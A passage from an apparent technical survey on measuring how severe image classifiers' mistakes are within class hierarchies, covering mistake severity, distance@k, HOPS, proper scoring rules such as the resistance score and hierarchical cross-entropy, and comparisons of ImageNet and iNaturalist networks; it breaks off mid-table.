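This is close to the maximum of 3, because most of the wrong classes are on the other side of the root. With 1,024 classes and a height of 10, the same calculation gives about 9.01. The chance level on large trees of this kind is about one below the maximum, so a severity of 8 out of 10 is about one level better than chance.

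Real trees are less regular, but their severities can be tested by randomly reassigning the classes to the leaves and recomputing the severity with the network's predictions held fixed. Repeating this a thousand times or so gives a range of severities for trees with the same shape but arbitrary groupings of classes. If almost none of the shuffles gives a severity as low as the original tree's, the match between the mistakes and the tree is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the predictions never change, the top-1 error is the same in every shuffle and can't explain the difference.

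Computing the average of these severities doesn't require simulation. A random shuffle is equally likely to place two different classes on any pair of leaves, so the expected height of a mistake is the mean height over all pairs. The small uneven tree with the goldfish and the jellyfish has 28 pairs: three at height 1, four at height 2, nine at height 3 and twelve at height 4. Their mean, the chance level, is 86/28, or about 3.07. A regular two-child tree with the same number of classes has a chance level of 2.43, so the shape of the tree alone changes the expected height by more than half a level.

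The shuffles are still needed to find how much the severity varies. If a network makes 1,000 mistakes and all of them confuse huskies with beagles, the severity in each shuffle depends only on where those two classes land in the tree. It will vary widely between shuffles, and the 1,000 mistakes are very little evidence about the rest of the tree. If the mistakes involve hundreds of different pairs, a shuffle will place some pairs close together and others far apart, and these differences largely cancel out.

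Karthik and colleagues shuffled the classes at the leaves of the hierarchy to compare how well different methods rank the classes. Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks on randomised trees, which tests something different because the network's predictions change as well as the tree.

Shuffling has a weakness on uneven trees because it moves the true classes along with the predicted ones. On the small uneven tree, a random wrong answer has a mean height of 19/7 (about 2.71) for a husky and 25/7 (about 3.57) for a minivan. A network that made random mistakes only on huskies would therefore score below the chance level of 3.07 without having learned anything about the hierarchy. The remedy is to keep the tree fixed, compute the mean height of a random wrong answer for the true class of each misclassified image, and average these means over all misclassified images.

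The lowest possible severity is also useful to know, since it can be well above 1. Sani and Anand report that among the 100 classes of FGVC-Aircraft, whose tree has a height of 3, the nearest other class is at height 1 for 46 classes, at height 2 for 41 and at height 3 for 13. Any mistake on one of those 13 has the maximum severity, however similar the two aeroplanes look. If a network's mistakes were spread evenly over the classes and always went to a nearest class, its severity would be 1.67. The cross-entropy network in the paper had a severity of 2.09, less than half a level above that minimum.

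The same effect raises severity scores on tieredImageNet-H. Garg and colleagues found that most of its classes have no neighbour at height 1, which helps explain why almost every method has a severity close to 7 there.

### Two networks with the same number of mistakes

The two averages rank the classifiers the same way when both have the same top-1 error because, by the identity, the one with the lower severity also has the lower average hierarchical distance. Lanus and colleagues similarly matched two invented models with different kinds of error, making one occasionally correct so that both had the same average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy.

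With real networks, a researcher has to find two that make nearly the same number of mistakes. Garg and colleagues argue that a good method should reduce the total distance without increasing the number of mistakes, and their method comes close to this on iNaturalist-19. Their network, trained with additional classifiers for the broader categories, made 14,859 mistakes against 14,846 for cross-entropy, averaged over three training runs. Its total distance was 33,732 against 35,458, or about 5 per cent lower. Because the number of mistakes barely changed, extra mild mistakes can't account for this reduction.

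*Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (Ke, 2025) compares two networks with exactly the same accuracy but a much larger difference in mistake severity. Diatoms are single-celled algae with patterned silica walls, and biologists use them to monitor water quality. Ke trained both networks to identify 82 species from microscope images. The flat network predicts the species directly. The hierarchical one predicts the class, order, family, genus and species in turn, choosing each from within the group it chose before.

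On 219 test images, each network identified 152 species correctly and got 67 wrong. (An appendix gives the flat network's accuracy as 67.9 per cent instead of 69.4, but no whole number of correct answers out of 219 produces that figure. It is probably the network's F1 score, 0.679, copied by mistake.)

| Nearest shared group | LCA height | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus | 1 | 62 | 45 |
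| Family | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Order | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Class | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| None of these | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistake severity | | 1.209 | 1.955 |

Of the hierarchical network's mistakes, 92.5 per cent stayed within the right genus, compared with 67.2 per cent of the flat network's. Ke describes the distance as the number of edges between the two species, but the figures are LCA heights, because two species in one genus are two edges apart and count as 1 here. The averages over all images are 0.370 for the hierarchical network and 0.598 for the flat one, the same reduction of 38.2 per cent, because the two networks made equal numbers of mistakes. The hierarchical network has no more mistakes than the flat one at any height threshold, so the result doesn't depend on how the heights are weighted.

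Sixty-seven mistakes is a small sample, though. The total distances are 81 and 131, a difference of 50. The flat network made 13 more mistakes at height 4, and if those had been confusions within a genus, the difference would shrink by 39. If the mistakes are independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in severity runs from 0.37 to 1.12. Luck in the choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half. The interval also leaves out variation between random divisions of the images and between training runs, which may be just as large. Ke used one division and reports a single result for each network.

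The networks also differed in how they were trained. Ke trained the hierarchical one in stages, starting with the broadest groups and adding one level at a time. The earlier stages used up to 3,522 images, while the final set contained 1,456. The paper doesn't describe any such preparation for the flat network. Some of the advantage at the genus level may therefore come from the extra images and labels, which a flat network could also have used.

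A more serious problem is that each stage used its own random split of training and test images. Ke doesn't say whether the final 219 test images were absent from the earlier training sets. If some were present, the hierarchical network had already been trained on their correct genus, which would reduce the mistakes that separate the two networks. A fairer trial would start both networks from the same pretrained model, keep the same test images out of training at every stage, and repeat the procedure over several random splits.

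## Scoring the full ranking and the full probability distribution

Mistake severity and average hierarchical distance use only the class that a network ranks first. An example from Karthik and colleagues has two flowers, rose and tulip, and two vehicles, car and bus. Two flowers or two vehicles meet at height 1 in the hierarchy, while a flower and a vehicle meet at height 2. Suppose a network gives a blurred photograph a probability of 0.40 for rose, 0.02 for tulip, 0.27 for car and 0.31 for bus. Its top class is rose, although it gives the two vehicles a combined probability of 0.58.

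Another network might give "rose" a probability of 0.97. If the photograph shows a rose, both networks score 0, and if it shows a bus, both score 2, so the score doesn't distinguish a near-guess from near-certainty. When the top answer is correct, as it is for seven images in ten at 70 per cent accuracy, the score also doesn't measure which wrong classes the network rated most probable. Scores that use the order of all the classes, or their probabilities, recover some of this information.

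### Averaging over the top k classes

The simplest extension is distance@k, the mean LCA height between the true class and each of the k highest-scoring classes. With $h$ for LCA height, $y$ for the true class and $\hat y_j$ for the class in place $j$, the score for one image is

$$\text{distance@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h(y, \hat y_j)$$

and the published figure is the mean over all test images. At least k − 1 of the k classes must be wrong, so the score mostly measures how close the wrong ones are. For a photograph of a pole, Karthik and colleagues prefer the list "pole, lamppost, tree" to "pole, person, building".

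Even a perfect ranking gets a worse distance@k as k grows, because only a few classes are close to the true one. In a tree with eight classes and two children at every inner node, the best possible ranking has heights of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Its distance@1 is 0, its distance@2 is 0.5 and its distance@4 is 1.25. At k = 8 every ranking scores 2.125, because every list contains all the classes.

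Distance@k also ignores order. Reversing the first four classes in this example moves the true class from first place to fourth, but distance@4 is still 1.25. Sani and Anand demonstrate this on CIFAR-100 by taking the best possible list of 20 classes for each test image and reversing it. Top-1 accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0, but distance@20 stayed at 2.06.

That figure of 2.06 is a useful floor for comparing scores. The paper gives a distance@20 of 3.19 for cross-entropy and 2.17 for Hier-COS, its own hierarchical network. The Hier-COS score is about a third lower, but subtracting the floor leaves 1.13 and 0.11, a tenfold difference. The subtraction doesn't recover information about the order of the classes, though. Two of the networks in the comparison put the top 20 classes in a correct order for about 64 and 74 per cent of the images, yet their distance@20 differed by only 0.01.

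Distance@5 also has a problem with very confident networks, because most of the score depends on classes that the network has almost ruled out. If a network gives "pole" a probability of 0.99, the next four classes share at most 0.01 but receive four-fifths of the weight.

### Scoring the order

Sani and Anand propose the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), which compares the order in which the network ranks the classes with the ideal order for the true class. The ideal order puts the true class first, then its siblings, then its more distant relatives.

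To compute it, we rank every class by its distance from the true class. The true class gets rank 0, the nearest group of other classes gets 1, the next group gets 2, and so on, skipping any height with no classes. Listing these ranks from lowest to highest gives the ideal sequence $z$. Listing them in the order of the network's probabilities, from most to least probable, gives the sequence $\hat z$. The penalty at each place is the difference between the two ranks, multiplied by a weight.

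The weights decrease down the list. The first place in the group of rank $r$ has weight $2^{-r}$, and the weights within the group decrease linearly towards $2^{-(r+1)}$. If the blurred photograph shows a rose, the calculation is as follows, with the last weight halfway between 1/4 and 1/8.

| Place | Ideal rank | Network's class | Its rank | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | rose | 0 | 0 | 1 |
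| 2 | 1 | bus | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | car | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | tulip | 1 | 1 | 3/16 |

The weighted differences add up to 0.6875. The last step is to divide by the total for the worst ranking $z^*$, which is the ideal one reversed, and subtract the result from 1:

$$\text{HOPS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j - \hat z_j|}{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j - z^*_j|}$$

where $\eta_j$ is the weight of place $j$. The reversed ranks are 2, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 3.125, so HOPS is 1 − 0.6875/3.125 = 0.78. The network loses about a fifth of the score for ranking both vehicles above the tulip, although its answer was correct.

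HOPS@k uses only the first k places. Its worst case is the ideal top k in reverse, and any ranking with a larger penalty scores 0. This can be very harsh. CIFAR-100 groups its classes in families of five, so the ideal top five are the true class and its four siblings. The reversed list contains the same five classes, so its total penalty is only about 1.3. A network that ranks the true class first, then two siblings, then two classes of rank 4 has a penalty of about 2.1 and scores 0. This helps explain why the cross-entropy network has a HOPS@5 of just 0.05 on CIFAR-100 despite an accuracy of 77.77 per cent.

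Sani and Anand's results on tieredImageNet-H suggest that accuracy should still be reported separately from HOPS, although they argue that HOPS covers both accuracy and severity and so makes it unnecessary to report several measures. Hier-COS has a HOPS of 0.94 on this dataset, although it misclassifies almost 28 per cent of the images, and cross-entropy has a HOPS of 0.58. A reader who saw only these scores would not know that cross-entropy is slightly more accurate.

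Sani and Anand designed both HOPS and Hier-COS, the network that has the highest HOPS on all four datasets. Its lead over the next-best method with a reported HOPS ranges from 0.01 on CIFAR-100 to 0.07 on iNaturalist-19 and tieredImageNet-H. But Sani and Anand report no HOPS for several older methods, whose other results they copied from Garg and colleagues. One of these combines a hierarchical loss with a decision rule based on expected distance. It would have been the most informative comparison, because its distance@20 on tieredImageNet-H is 6.03, against 6.02 for Hier-COS. HOPS fixes a defect of distance@k, but many other weights are possible, and nobody has yet shown that the ones it uses match what users of a ranked list care about.

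Ranking scores have been used for search engines for much longer. The best known, normalised discounted cumulative gain, divides each item's relevance by a logarithm of its position in the list, then adds up the results. Sani and Anand object that this discount is the same for every tree, however many siblings the true class has. They also object to a version that defines relevance by path length, because it can disagree with LCA height on an uneven tree. This second objection assumes LCA height is the right distance.

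### What makes a scoring rule proper

A ranking leaves out the probability the network assigns to each class. In *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) ask which scores can evaluate these probabilities fairly and also account for the tree.

A scoring rule takes the probabilities that a model reported and the class that turned out to be correct, and returns a number. Lower is better here. Suppose the probabilities for the blurred photograph are true, meaning that of all the photographs that look like this one, 40 per cent show roses, 31 per cent buses, and so on. Write $q$ for the true probabilities and $p$ for the reported ones. The rule $S$ is proper if no report has a lower expected score than the truth:

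$$\sum_i q_i\,S(q,i) \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\,S(p,i) \quad\text{for every } p$$

A scoring rule in which lower scores are better is strictly proper if every false report has a higher expected score than the truthful one. The idea is important in weather forecasting, where a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent should gain nothing by announcing 10 per cent.

Two strictly proper scoring rules are in common use, and neither uses the class hierarchy. The logarithmic score is cross-entropy. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities, counting the true class as 1 and the others as 0. If the photograph shows a rose, the Brier score is 0.60² + 0.02² + 0.27² + 0.31², or about 0.53.

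Top-1 error is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If an image has a 0.40 chance of being a rose and every other class is less likely, answering "rose" gives the lowest expected error, 60 per cent, so misreporting the probabilities can't improve the score. But every report that ranks "rose" first has the same expected error, whether it gives "rose" a probability of 0.40 or 0.97.

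LCA distance isn't even proper. On the four-class tree, the expected distance of answering "rose" is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 2 + 0.31 \times 2 = 1.18$$

and that of answering "bus" is

$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 2 = 1.11$$

"Bus" is the safer answer because the photograph probably shows a vehicle. A model that reports the true probabilities answers "rose" and has an expected score of 1.18. If it falsely swapped the probabilities for rose and bus, it would answer "bus" and have a better expected score of 1.11.

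Hilfiker and colleagues prove the same point with three classes. Two are siblings, and the third hangs directly from the root, which has height 2. The true probabilities are 1/3 and 1/3 − δ for the siblings and 1/3 + δ for the third class. A model that outputs the true probabilities predicts the third class, with an expected distance of 4/3 − 2δ. A model that predicts the second sibling has an expected distance of 1 + 2δ, which is lower whenever δ is less than 1/12. At δ = 0.05, the expected distance is 1.23 for the third class and 1.10 for the second sibling.

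Averaging the distance over all classes, weighted by their reported probabilities, doesn't solve the problem because it favours overconfidence. The best report always puts all the probability on the class with the lowest expected distance. For the blurred photograph, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected score of 1.16, while putting all the probability on "bus" gives a lower, and so better, expected score of 1.11.

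This doesn't make LCA distance a bad measure of an answer. The problem arises because each model answers with its most probable class, which doesn't always have the lowest expected distance. If every model instead answered with the class of lowest expected distance, reporting the true probabilities would give the answer "bus", and no other report could do better. The score would then be proper for the same reason that top-1 error is, but still not strictly proper.

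Hilfiker and colleagues note that sorting all the classes by expected distance lowers a network's distance@k without retraining, and they take this as a sign that the measure can be gamed. The criticism is fair if distance@k is meant to test the probabilities. But the new order is an improvement for a person who reads the list and wants close alternatives on it.

### The resistance score

Hilfiker and colleagues propose the resistance score as a strictly proper alternative. Its name comes from electrical circuits. If every edge between two nodes is a resistor of one unit, the electrical resistance between any two nodes can serve as their distance. In a tree there is only one route between two nodes, so the resistance is simply the path length $d$. For reported probabilities $p$ and true class $i$, the score is

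$$S_{\text{res}}(p,i) = \sum_j p_j\,d(i,j) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} p_j\,p_k\,d(j,k)$$

The first sum is the expected distance from the true class. Used alone, it would favour overconfidence. The second is the mean distance between two classes drawn independently from the reported probabilities. Subtracting half of the second sum rewards a model for spreading its probability when the class is uncertain.

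If all the leaves have the same depth, path length is twice the LCA height, and the score becomes

$$S_{\text{res}}(p,i) = 2\sum_j p_j\,h(i,j) - \sum_{j,k} p_j\,p_k\,h(j,k)$$

For the blurred photograph, the expected height is 1.18 from rose and 1.11 from bus, as before. The mean height between two classes drawn from the reported probabilities is about 1.158. The score is therefore 2 × 1.18 − 1.158 ≈ 1.20 if the photograph shows a rose and 2 × 1.11 − 1.158 ≈ 1.06 if it shows a bus.

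Averaged over all four possible true classes, the true report scores 1.16. Swapping the figures for rose and bus raises the expected score to 1.19, and reporting certainty in "bus" raises it to 2.22. The resistance score puts the three reports in the right order, whereas top-1 LCA distance rates both false reports as better than the true one.

On a tree, we can see why this works by considering one edge at a time. The edge above a node lies on the path between two classes only if exactly one of them is below that node. Let $P$ be the total probability that the model assigns to the classes below it. If the true class is among them, the edge adds $(1-P)$ to the first term of the score and subtracts $P(1-P)$ through the second, leaving $(1-P)^2$. If the true class is elsewhere, the edge leaves $P^2$. The resistance score is therefore the Brier score with the broader categories included, since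 it sums the squared errors for every class and every category below the root. If the photograph shows a rose, the four classes contribute 0.53, and "flower" and "vehicle" contribute 0.58² each, which again gives 1.20.

Each squared error has its lowest expected value when $P$ is the true probability of that category, so the sum does too. The sum includes a term for each class, so only the true probabilities minimize its expected value, and the score is strictly proper. Hilfiker and colleagues prove this more generally, for any connected graph. If the tree has no categories between the root and the classes, the score ranks reports exactly as the Brier score does.

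The shape of the tree also affects the sum. A category with only one child has the same probability as that child, so the sum counts the same squared error twice. This is another reason to delete such nodes before scoring.

### Hierarchical cross-entropy as a score

The logarithmic score has a hierarchical relative too. Bertinetto and colleagues introduced hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) as a training loss, but it also works as a score. It follows the path from the root to the true class and takes the logarithm of the probability of each step:

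$$\text{HXE}(p,i) = -\sum_{v} e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(v)}\,\ln\frac{P_v}{P_{\text{parent}(v)}}$$

Here $v$ runs over the nodes on the path below the root, and $P_v$ is the total probability of the classes under $v$. With α = 0, the fractions multiply out to the probability of the true class, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α puts relatively more weight on the steps near the root.

Urbani and colleagues proved in 2024 that a family of scores containing HXE is proper. Hilfiker and colleagues extend the proof in three steps to show that HXE is strictly proper.

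Splitting the logarithm of each fraction into two and collecting the terms for each node turns the score into $-\sum_v w_v \ln P_v$. A broader category has the weight $w_v = e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(v)}(1-e^{-\alpha})$, and the true class keeps its full weight $e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(v)}$. The weights along any path from the root to a class add up to $e^{-\alpha}$, however deep the class is. On the four-class tree with α at 0.5, for example, the category's weight of 0.24 and the class's weight of 0.37 add up to 0.61.

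The expected score is $-\sum_v w_v Q_v \ln P_v$, where $Q_v$ is the true probability of node $v$. It is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) in the reported probabilities, so it has at most one minimum.

The bowl's minimum is at the true probabilities. Starting from there, adding a tiny amount to one class's probability lowers the expected score in proportion to the sum of the weights on that class's path, which is the same for every class. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the other classes lose as much as this one gains, and the effects cancel. The bowl is therefore flat at the true probabilities, and any other report has a higher expected score.

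A strictly proper score can still be almost insensitive to some errors. With α at 0.5, the step to a class ten levels below the root has a weight of e⁻⁵, about one-ninetieth of the weight of the first step. On a deep tree, a network can therefore confuse closely related breeds with almost no effect on its HXE.

### Ten classifiers on ImageNet

Hilfiker and colleagues tested these scores on ten pretrained networks, using the 50,000 validation images of the 1,000-class ImageNet challenge. Some were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and others were transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. They reduced WordNet to a tree of 1,816 nodes using the longest-path rule of Bertinetto and colleagues. They don't mention deleting the nodes with only one child. HXE uses α = 0.5 throughout, and lower is better in every column.

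| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Distance@5 | Brier | HXE | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9 | 6.468 | 0.263 | 0.048 | 1.011 |
| Swin-Tiny | 18.6 | 6.320 | 0.274 | 0.049 | 1.057 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.6 | 7.163 | 0.296 | 0.050 | 1.084 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.2 | 5.974 | 0.299 | 0.044 | 1.103 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 20.7 | 6.190 | 0.301 | 0.055 | 1.177 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3 | 6.102 | 0.322 | 0.056 | 1.257 |
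| MobileNetV3-Large | 24.7 | 6.303 | 0.382 | 0.072 | 1.599 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 6.228 | 0.411 | 0.066 | 1.616 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 30.6 | 6.754 | 0.424 | 0.071 | 1.686 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 32.3 | 6.459 | 0.433 | 0.069 | 1.734 |

Distance@5 has almost no relation to top-1 error, with a rank correlation of −0.07 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). ResNet-50 has the third-lowest error but the worst distance@5, worse even than that of a network that misclassifies almost 13 per cent more of the images. Hilfiker and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, a known problem with this type of network, which leaves very little probability for the classes ranked after the first. That is plausible, but they don't report how well calibrated this ResNet-50 is.

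A score that always agreed with accuracy would be redundant, so a low correlation with accuracy isn't a fault in itself. The resistance score is nearly redundant in this sense. Its rank correlation with top-1 error is 0.99, and only ViT-S/16 and EfficientNet-B2 swap places. The Brier score, which ignores the tree, puts all ten networks in the same order as the resistance score in this table, although the paper gives their correlation as 0.99. Using the tree therefore added nothing to the Brier score for ranking these ten networks. The HXE ranking differs more from the accuracy ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 with top-1 error and ViT-S/16 in first place.

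The tree matters more for individual images. For one photograph of a tabby cat, ResNet-50 predicts the correct class and Swin-Tiny predicts "tiger cat". ResNet-50 has the better Brier score, 0.220 against 0.748. But Swin-Tiny gives about 83 per cent of its probability to cats, against 70 per cent for ResNet-50, and it has the better resistance score (1.018 against 1.371) and the better HXE (0.022 against 0.048).

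The two hierarchical scores can also rank networks differently. For an image of a hotdog, ViT-S/16 gives "bagel" a probability of 0.761 and "hotdog" only 0.008. Swin-Tiny's top answer is "hook", at 0.221, but it gives "hotdog" 0.173. ViT-S/16 has the better HXE, 0.288 against 0.475, because it put most of its probability in the right broad category. Swin-Tiny has the better resistance score, 6.521 against 7.515, because it gave the true class far more probability and spread the rest.

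Another photograph shows a vizsla and a moped about equally prominently, but its only label is "vizsla". ConvNeXt-Tiny assigns a probability of 0.488 to the dog, 0.137 to the moped and 0.058 to "motor scooter". ViT-S/16 assigns 0.428 to the dog and most of the rest to other hunting dogs. ViT-S/16 does better on both hierarchical scores, even though ConvNeXt-Tiny recognised both objects. When Hilfiker and colleagues counted "vizsla" and "moped" as equally likely to be correct, ConvNeXt-Tiny did better on every score. They expect such cases to average out over ImageNet, but a score that assumes one true class is unsuitable for a collection where many photographs show several objects.

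### Choosing a score for a purpose

The right score depends on how the network's output is used. If a machine acts on a single answer, the probabilities behind it have no further effect. The counts of mistakes at each height in the hierarchy are then the most relevant evidence, and it doesn't matter whether the score is proper.

A plant-identification app might instead show its user five species to compare with the plant. If the user looks at all five, their order hardly matters and distance@5 is reasonable, provided the tester also reports the floor for the class tree and how often the true species is on the list. If users tend to stop at the first plausible picture, order matters much more and HOPS@5 suits the app better, although its cut-off at zero can hide large differences between poor lists.

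Strictly proper scores are appropriate when someone will use the probabilities themselves, such as a doctor who combines them with other test results. The resistance score has no parameter to tune and weights errors equally at every level of the tree. Hilfiker and colleagues recommend HXE when the broad category is the main concern. HXE also penalizes confident errors much more heavily, because it becomes infinite if the true class has a probability of zero, while the resistance score can never exceed the longest path in the tree.

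The resistance score also applies to classifiers that can stop at a broader category, because path length is defined for every node. Such a classifier can give "dog" a probability of 0.6 without dividing it among the breeds. HXE has no obvious extension to this case, since its proof depends on the weights adding up to the same total for every possible answer, and a path that ends at "dog" leaves out the last steps.

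## Whether more accurate classifiers make milder mistakes

The paper that revived interest in mistake severity, by Bertinetto and colleagues, opens with a plot of well-known deep networks tested on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The plot compares each network's top-1 error with the heights of its mistakes in WordNet. Top-1 error had fallen steeply in the years before 2019, but the distribution of heights had barely changed, so the mistakes that newer networks still made were about as severe as before.

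This finding concerns how severe mistakes are, so a more accurate network can still give fewer absurd answers overall. Suppose an older network misclassifies 40 per cent of photographs and a newer one 20 per cent, and a tenth of each network's mistakes are absurd. The share of photographs given an absurd answer then falls from 4 to 2 per cent.

The mix of classes in ImageNet doesn't by itself produce this pattern of LCA heights. Bertinetto and colleagues drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs and plotted the LCA heights between their classes. The distribution somewhat resembled that of the networks' mistakes but was substantially different. This check doesn't explain why the pattern stayed the same as networks improved. Bertinetto and colleagues suspected that part of the reason was that few modern training methods used class relationships.

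### Ten networks in numbers

More recently, Hilfiker and colleagues reported top-1 error and average hierarchical distance for their ten ImageNet networks. Dividing each network's average distance by its error gives its mistake severity.

| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Average hierarchical distance | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9 | 1.335 | 7.46 |
| Swin-Tiny | 18.6 | 1.391 | 7.48 |
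| ResNet-50 | 19.6 | 1.493 | 7.62 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 20.7 | 1.570 | 7.58 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.2 | 1.603 | 7.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3 | 1.702 | 7.63 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 24.7 | 1.907 | 7.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 2.413 | 7.99 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 30.6 | 2.495 | 8.15 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 32.3 | 2.629 | 8.14 |

Severity falls fairly steadily here as the networks become more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between error and severity. But the fall is small: between the bottom and top rows, top-1 error drops by 45 per cent and severity by 8 per cent. Average severity over all images, including those classified correctly, halves, and about seven-eighths of that improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from fewer mistakes rather than milder ones.

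The mistakes that more accurate networks avoid are, on balance, fairly severe. Per 1,000 photographs, MobileNetV3-Small makes 323 mistakes with a total distance of 2,629, and ConvNeXt-Tiny makes 179 with a total of 1,335. The difference is 144 mistakes and 1,294 units of distance, or about 9.0 per mistake, which is higher than either network's mean. Still, ConvNeXt-Tiny's mean is only 0.7 lower than MobileNetV3-Small's.

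These architectures date from 2016 to 2022, and most of the networks are small. The table therefore can't show whether the slow decline has continued in the large models of 2025 and 2026.

### Why the contest rankings agreed

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge dropped their hierarchical score because it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error. That may seem to conflict with the claim that severity is worth measuring separately, but the two fit together. The contest score was an average over all images, which is the product of an error rate and a severity. If every entry has nearly the same severity, the average is nearly proportional to the error rate and has to give the same ranking. (The contest counted the best of five labels, so strictly the error rate was top-5 error and the severity was that of the best guess.)

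Hilfiker and colleagues found that average distance and top-1 error put all ten networks in the same order. Severities would have to differ a lot to change that order. For example, if two networks have errors of 20 and 22 per cent, the first has the lower average distance unless its severity is more than 10 per cent higher than the second's. In the table above, the highest severity is only 9 per cent above the lowest, and the networks with fewer mistakes usually have the lower severity too, which pushes their average distances further apart.

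The organisers' observation was therefore correct, but it provides little evidence about severity, because the rankings would agree whether severity stayed constant or decreased as error fell.

### Species photographs and a vision transformer

Sani and Anand report a much larger drop in severity on iNaturalist-19, which has 1,010 species. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with ordinary cross-entropy and compared them, then combined the transformer with Hier-COS, their method for building the hierarchy into a network's features. They ran the same comparison on tieredImageNet-H, which uses the WordNet tree.

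| Network | iNaturalist-19 accuracy (%) | iNaturalist-19 severity | tieredImageNet-H accuracy (%) | tieredImageNet-H severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 70.86 | 2.23 | 73.63 | 6.95 |
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 78.39 | 1.72 | 75.10 | 6.77 |
| Transformer, Hier-COS | 80.81 | 1.73 | 74.71 | 6.60 |

On iNaturalist-19, the transformer with cross-entropy makes about 75 fewer mistakes per 1,000 photographs than the ResNet-50, and its total distance is about 278 lower. The reduction averages 3.7 units per mistake avoided, well above the ResNet-50's mean of 2.23 per mistake. The transformer mostly avoids confusions between distantly related species but still makes many within a genus.

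Hier-COS raises accuracy by a further 2.4 percentage points, but severity stays at about 1.7 because the mistakes it removes are about as severe as the ones that remain. On tieredImageNet-H, the same change of method lowers accuracy slightly and severity by 0.17. Accuracy and severity can therefore move together, separately or in opposite directions, even between the same two training methods.

Accuracy alone does not explain the transformer's milder mistakes well. On tieredImageNet-H, the ResNet-18 of Bertinetto and colleagues had an accuracy of 68.42 per cent and a severity of 6.97. The ResNet-50 is about 5 points more accurate, but its severity is only 0.02 lower. The transformer is another 1.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50, and its severity is 0.18 lower. The pattern on iNaturalist-19 is similar. Accuracy rises by 15 points and severity falls by 0.20 from the ResNet-18 to the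 ResNet-50, while accuracy rises by 7.5 points and severity falls by 0.51 from the ResNet-50 to the transformer. These comparisons are only rough because the two ResNets come from different papers with different training set-ups.

Something other than accuracy seems to make the transformer's mistakes milder, but the comparison can't isolate it. For the cross-entropy baseline, Sani and Anand froze a transformer pretrained on other images and trained only a new output layer. Its architecture, its pretraining and the way they adapted it could each have contributed. Giving a ResNet-50 the same pretraining and adapting it in the same way would help separate these causes.

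The result weakens the suspicion that severity stayed flat because training did not use the hierarchy. The transformer's loss did not use it either, yet on iNaturalist-19 the transformer has lower severity than every convolutional network in the comparison, including those trained with the hierarchy.

### Seventy-five models and unfamiliar photographs

The largest comparison is by Shi and colleagues, who measured severity on ImageNet for 75 models. Of these, 36 were vision-only models trained on ImageNet's class labels, and 39 were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels.

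Their distance is based on information content. With equally likely classes, it simplifies to

$$D = \log_2 n$$

where $n$ is the number of classes in the smallest category that contains both the prediction and the truth. The longest possible distance is $\log_2 1000$, or about 9.97. As with mistake severity, the mean covers misclassified images only. The paper's formula could be read as an average over all images, but a ResNet-18 with an error of 30.2 per cent could then score at most about 3.0, and the reported figure is 6.643.

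| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean distance | Equivalent category size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 6.643 | 100 classes |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 6.539 | 93 classes |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 57.9 | 6.327 | 80 classes |
| CLIP, larger ResNet version | 64.1 | 6.166 | 72 classes |

Within each family, the more accurate model makes milder mistakes, and this pattern extends well beyond these four models. On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and mean distance is 0.986 for the vision-only models and 0.969 for the vision-language models. (The paper gives all its correlations without their signs.) Correlations this high are compatible with a trend that looks flat, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. From the ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50, accuracy rises by 3.5 points and the equivalent category shrinks from 100 classes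 to 93. A decline that small could easily look flat on a plot of severity.

Pooling the two families lowers the correlation to 0.417. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP is 15 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, yet its mean distance is shorter. The shorter mean doesn't establish that CLIP makes fewer severe mistakes, because extra mistakes of below-average severity would also lower it. Per 1,000 photographs, CLIP makes 154 more mistakes than the ordinary ResNet-50, and its total distance is about 918 units greater, or 6.0 per extra mistake.

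Shi and colleagues' main test was whether severity predicts accuracy on unusual pictures. They used ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-v2, which is the closest match to the original photographs. The table shows how accuracy on each collection correlates with ImageNet accuracy ("Acc.") and with mean distance on ImageNet ("Dist.").

| Test collection | All 75: Acc. | All 75: Dist. | Vision-only: Acc. | Vision-only: Dist. | Vision-language: Acc. | Vision-language: Dist. |
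|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.980 | 0.582 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
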